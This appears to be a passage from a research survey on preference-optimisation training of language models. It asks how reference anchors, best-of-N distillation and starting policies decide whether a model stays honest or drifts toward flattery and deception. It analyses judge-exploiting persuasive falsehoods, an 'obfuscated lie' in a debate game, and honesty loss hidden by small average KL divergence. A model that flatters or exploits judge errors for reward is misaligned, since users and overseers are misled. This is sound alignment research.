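COMAL runs the KL chain on a language model and is proved to converge to an exact equilibrium under the support condition described earlier. In practice, Liu and colleagues make three passes through 60,000 prompts and replace the reference after each one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two rival methods deteriorated soon after the first pass unless the penalty was much stronger, so Liu and colleagues gave COMAL a weak penalty in the first pass and one 50 times stronger in the next two. This order happens to suit an honest start, because a weak penalty in the first round brings an exact chain near the equilibrium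 closest to the start, although a single training pass may not come close to an exact round.

The final model won at least 60.2% of comparisons against each rival method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and at least 56.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues recognise that a moving reference might let the policy drift too far from its start, and they check for this with six standard benchmarks, none of which tests honesty. With Llama, the general knowledge score rose from 63.5 to 64.9, and the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 66.4 to 63.3. Their small synthetic game, in which three replies beat each other in a circle, could not reveal dependence on the start either, because it has only one equilibrium, with probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

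Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, replace both the opponent and the reference with the current policy after a fixed number of steps. They prove that the divergence from the reference to its nearest equilibrium falls in every exact round until the reference is an equilibrium. They also state that the game's equilibrium is unique, in which case the start could not affect the limit. But an equilibrium is not unique if it uses two replies that win equally often against every reply, because their joint probability can be split between them in any proportion.

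In their safety experiments, three rounds of training lowered a fine-tuned Gemma-2B's harmfulness score, as measured by a cost model, from 11.3 to −3.9 on one set of prompts and from 6.4 to −11.4 on another. They also trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds and found small gains in general ability. Each experiment started from only one fine-tuned model, so the results can't show whether a different start would have changed the outcome.

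### Repeatedly keeping the best of N replies

Best-of-N distillation samples N replies from a model, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the model to produce such replies directly. Each new round samples from the model trained in the previous round. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Faster WIND* that T exact rounds are the same as one round with N^T samples from the original model. Five rounds of best-of-4 are therefore the same as one round of best-of-1,024. If 1% of the original model's replies have the top score, the chance that none of the 1,024 samples has it is 0.99^1024, or about 0.003%.

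They prove that the limit is the original policy restricted to the top-scoring replies and rescaled. Honest and flattering replies that tie for the top score keep their original odds relative to each other, as they do for a single learner with fixed rewards in the KL chain.

But best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so a tiny gap displaces honest replies as fast as a large one. Suppose 90% of the original replies are honest and the other 10% are flattering and score one millionth higher. A best-of-4 reply is honest only if all four samples are. The honest share falls to 0.9^4, or 65.6%, after one round, 18.5% after two and 0.1% after three. With the same gap, the KL chain with η = 1 would take about two million rounds to bring the honest share down to half.

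Yang and colleagues also analyse a version that mixes the original model back in. Each new policy is a weighted geometric average of the best-of-N policy, the latest policy and the original. They prove that it converges to an equilibrium of a game in which each player maximises the logarithm of a win rate, minus β times the KL divergence from the original. In that equilibrium, a reply's probability is proportional to

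(original probability) × (share of replies that score no higher)^(1/β).

This permanent pull isn't always enough to preserve honesty. In the 90% honest example, solving the equation for β = 0.5 gives 87.3% honesty. For β = 0.25, no solution includes any honest replies, because the logarithm of their win rate falls without limit as they become rarer. The ordinary win rate doesn't fall without limit, and a penalised game based on it keeps honesty at 76.8% for β = 0.5 and 54.9% for β = 0.25.

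Their faster algorithm, WIND, uses this ordinary win rate and a fixed reference. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the model kept improving on mathematics and general knowledge over three iterations. In their simulations of best-of-N, they drew the scores for 100 replies at random, so ties were practically impossible.

### Why two anchors differ in kind

The two anchors in Proximal Point Nash Learning are the latest reference z = (x, y), with penalty weight α, and the original model z₀ = (x₀, y₀), with penalty weight β. A round solves the game

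x′ᵀAy′ − α KL(x′, x) − β KL(x′, x₀) + α KL(y′, y) + β KL(y′, y₀).

The row player's solution is

x′(a) ∝ x(a)^(α/(α+β)) · x₀(a)^(β/(α+β)) · exp((Ay′)_a/(α+β)).

When the chain comes to rest, x′ equals x, and the formula simplifies to

x(a) ∝ x₀(a) exp((Ay)_a/β).

The latest reference stabilizes learning but does not affect the limit, which depends only on the game, the original model and β.

Convergence follows from an identity like the one for the ordinary chain. Let z_β be the solution of the game whose only penalty is the one towards the original.

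1. Take logarithms in the formulas for x′ and x_β. For each, this gives an expression that is the same for all actions. Subtract one from the other.
2. Average the difference over the actions, with x_β(a) − x′(a) as the weights. The constants drop out because these weights sum to zero.
3. Do the same for the column player and add the results. The payoff terms cancel, leaving

α KL(z_β, z) = (α + β) KL(z_β, z′) + α KL(z′, z) + β KL(z′, z_β).

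Each round therefore multiplies the divergence of z_β from the reference by at most α/(α + β). With α = 1 and β = 0.01, the divergence at least halves every 70 rounds. Two runs with the same original model converge to the same policy, even if their latest references started far apart. Tiapkin and colleagues prove a similar geometric rate and contrast their penalised target with COMAL's exact equilibrium.

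The next table applies this to the debate table, with Alice starting at 90% honest and Bob challenging half the time.

| Training | Alice's honesty in the limit | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference replaced, η = 1 | 58.9% | 0 |
| Two anchors, β = 1 | 87.8% | 0.50 |
| Two anchors, β = 0.1 | 81.8% | 0.14 |
| Two anchors, β = 0.01 | 93.7% | 0.002 |
| Closest equilibrium | 94.7% | 0 |

A small permanent penalty brings Alice close to the honest equilibrium nearest her start and adds very little exploitability. Honesty dips at β = 0.1 because that penalty is weak enough for Alice to exploit Bob's mistakes but strong enough to keep Bob making them.

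Like any fixed reference, the original model also limits how much honesty declines when it receives slightly less reward than deception. If the original odds of honesty are R to 1, honesty remains more likely than deception as long as deception's reward advantage is below β log R. With odds of 99 to 1 and β = 0.01, the threshold is 0.046, and an advantage of 0.1 would reduce the probability of honesty to less than 0.5%.

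Nash Prox, the practical version, replaces the latest reference with a moving average of recent policies. Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with it and had a larger model compare the replies. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the model it started from and 56.3% against Online IPO, which penalises distance only from the original model. The second anchor therefore seems to help training even though it doesn't affect the theoretical limit.

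Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use only the original reference. To keep learning stable, each update takes a trial step, then computes the real step using the opponent's policy at the trial point. They prove that the method converges from any initial policy to the solution determined by the reference. They also prove that with a uniform reference, a suitably small β brings exploitability below any chosen ε in a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε. Their experiments with Gemma-2-2B used the same model as the initial policy and the reference, so the experiments did not separate the two influences.

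| Method | Anchor | Proved limit | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMAL | Latest policy | An exact equilibrium | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Latest policy | An exact equilibrium | Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B |
| WIND | Original model | The penalised equilibrium | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Nash Prox | Original model and recent average | The penalised equilibrium (for exact replacement) | Gemma-3-4B |
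| EGPO | Original model | The penalised equilibrium | Gemma-2-2B |

### Reaching an exact equilibrium without forgetting the start

Mathematicians have long known methods that end at an exact solution and still remember where they began. Benjamin Halpern published one in 1967. Applied to a game, it solves each round with a squared-distance penalty and then moves the solution part of the way back to the start:

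z_{k+1} = λ_k z₀ + (1 − λ_k) J(z_k).

Here J(z_k) is the solution of the round with reference z_k, and λ_k is the strength of the pull. The pull must fade to zero, or the limit would not be an equilibrium. It must also fade slowly enough that the λ_k sum to infinity, or the total pull could be too small to correct the early drift. A common choice is λ_k = 1/(k + 2). The limit is then the Euclidean projection of the start onto the Nash set, which is the equilibrium closest to the start in ordinary distance.

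In the two-by-two checking game, both players start at 50:50, and the penalty is the squared distance between the old and new policies. Without the pull, the chain ends at 52.9% deception. With it, deception is 51.5% after one round and 50.3% after nine, and it keeps approaching 50%. The method is slow because each new reference contains some of the start. After nine rounds, Bob's reference still skips 5% of checks.

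Mikhail Solodov and Benar Svaiter found another way in 2000. Each round of their method produces a linear inequality that every solution satisfies. A second inequality records the progress so far. The method then finds the points that satisfy both inequalities and moves to the one closest to the original start. The limit is again the Euclidean projection.

The closest equilibrium can depend on whether closeness is measured by Euclidean distance or KL divergence. In the debate table with the honest start, the equilibrium closest in Euclidean distance is 92.5% honest, while the one closest in KL divergence is 94.7% honest. Euclidean distance also suits language models poorly compared with KL divergence, which can be estimated from sampled replies and their log probabilities alone.

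In 2003 Heinz Bauschke and Patrick Combettes extended the projection approach to Bregman distances, which include the KL divergence. For two-player zero-sum matrix games, the results above lead to a simple method: train with two anchors until the policy is close to its limit, halve β, and repeat. Each stage converges to the penalised solution for its β, and those solutions approach the closest equilibrium as β goes to zero. Because α can stay large, individual rounds remain stable even when β is tiny, but the number of rounds in each stage grows roughly in proportion to α/β.

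A KL method that uses inequalities can finish in a finite number of steps.

1. Start with z = z₀ and find a pure best response for each player, x̂ against y and ŷ against x.
2. Every equilibrium (x*, y*) satisfies x*ᵀAŷ ≥ x̂ᵀAy*, because the left side is at least the value of the game and the right side is at most that value. Add this inequality to a list.
3. Replace z with the profile that has the smallest KL divergence from z₀ among those satisfying the whole list, and return to the first step.

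If z is not an equilibrium, it violates the new inequality, so no pair of best responses can come up twice. There are finitely many pairs, so the process must stop at an equilibrium. Every equilibrium satisfies all the inequalities on the list, so none can be closer to the start.

In the debate table, one inequality is enough. Bob's best response to the honest start is to challenge, and Alice's best response when Bob challenges half the time is the obfuscated lie. Given these responses, the inequality holds only if the probabilities of a plain lie and of an unchallenged answer sum to zero or less, so both must be zero. The closest profile that satisfies it is the equilibrium with 94.7% honesty.

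A language-model version would have to store an opponent for every inequality and estimate win rates against all these opponents. Sampling errors in these estimates could produce inequalities that wrongly exclude the honest equilibrium. Halving β in stages would be easier to try because it requires only the original model and the latest one.

### Does a permanent anchor make the model worse?

A designer might accept some exploitability but not a much weaker model, and the evidence is mixed on how much a fixed reference weakens the model. Wang and colleagues found that Magnetic Preference Optimization did worse when they kept its reference fixed. COMAL trains each pass with INPO, which normally keeps its reference fixed, but replaces the reference between passes. A Qwen model trained with COMAL won 57.9% of comparisons against one trained with ordinary INPO at the same penalty strength. However,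 Zhou and colleagues found that EGPO, which keeps its reference fixed, won between 50.6% and 53.1% of comparisons against checkpoints trained by Magnetic Preference Optimization. EGPO also uses a different learning rule, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the fixed reference.

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest case for a permanent anchor. It takes SPPO, a self-play method, and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. After three iterations, the penalty raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 28.5% to 35.4%. The gain was about 5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 1 point for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Without the penalty, performance began to fall after the third iteration and did not pass its earlier peak within nine iterations.

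Tang and colleagues suggest that the judge is the cause. It had only 0.4 billion parameters, and a judge that small may be accurate only for replies like those the original model writes. As the policy moves away from that model, it can learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors. This is a serious concern for honesty, because one way to exploit those errors is to write persuasive false replies.

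They also give a synthetic example in which several replies are equally good. Self-play without a penalty can collapse onto one of them, while a penalty that rewards variety keeps several in use. With Mistral-7B, a KL penalty towards the original model also made replies more varied. If honest and dishonest replies tie, collapsing onto one reply could remove either kind.

### Evidence on starting points

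Language models trained by reinforcement learning tend to stay near their start, even without an explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with training on example answers. When the two did equally well on a new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had usually moved less in KL divergence and forgotten less of what it could do before. They argue that a learner that samples its own answers and reinforces the successful ones tends towards the closest successful policy. This explanation resembles the one-learner formula.

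In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied where each round of training should begin. Restarting from the base model was robust but limited how far training could improve the policy. With other starting points, the policy often failed to recover after exploiting errors in the reward model in an early round. So in practice the effects of an early policy can persist, even when that policy is bad.

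*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps and occasionally reset the reference to a recent version of the policy. It reports that the resets let performance keep improving after the penalty for moving away from an old reference had begun to limit it. These three studies measure task performance, forgetting and reward, but none compares honest and dishonest versions of the same starting model.

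### Staying close is not the same as staying honest

A small average KL divergence can hide a complete loss of honesty on the prompts where honesty matters. Suppose 1% of prompts tempt the model to deceive, and training takes it from 99% honest to 1% honest on those prompts while leaving the rest unchanged. The divergence on a tempting prompt is

0.99 log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.50.

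Averaged over all prompts, this is only 0.045. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.00045 per prompt, and deception offsets it if it raises the win rate on the tempting prompts by 4.5 percentage points. Designers could apply a larger β to those prompts, but only if they can identify them in advance.

Few papers in this literature measure honesty directly. Tang and colleagues report that their penalty improved truthfulness and honesty scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. But a reward model may give high scores to replies that only sound honest, and the study compared training methods rather than starting models.

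A direct experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model to answer truthfully and another to flatter. Each copy would be the initial policy in half of the runs and the original anchor in half, covering all four combinations. If every round runs to completion, the two-anchor theory predicts that final honesty depends on the original anchor, not the initial policy. The experimenters could then let the reference move and score the replies against known facts. They would use some prompts where the judge rates honest and flattering replies equally and others where it rates flattering replies slightly higher.
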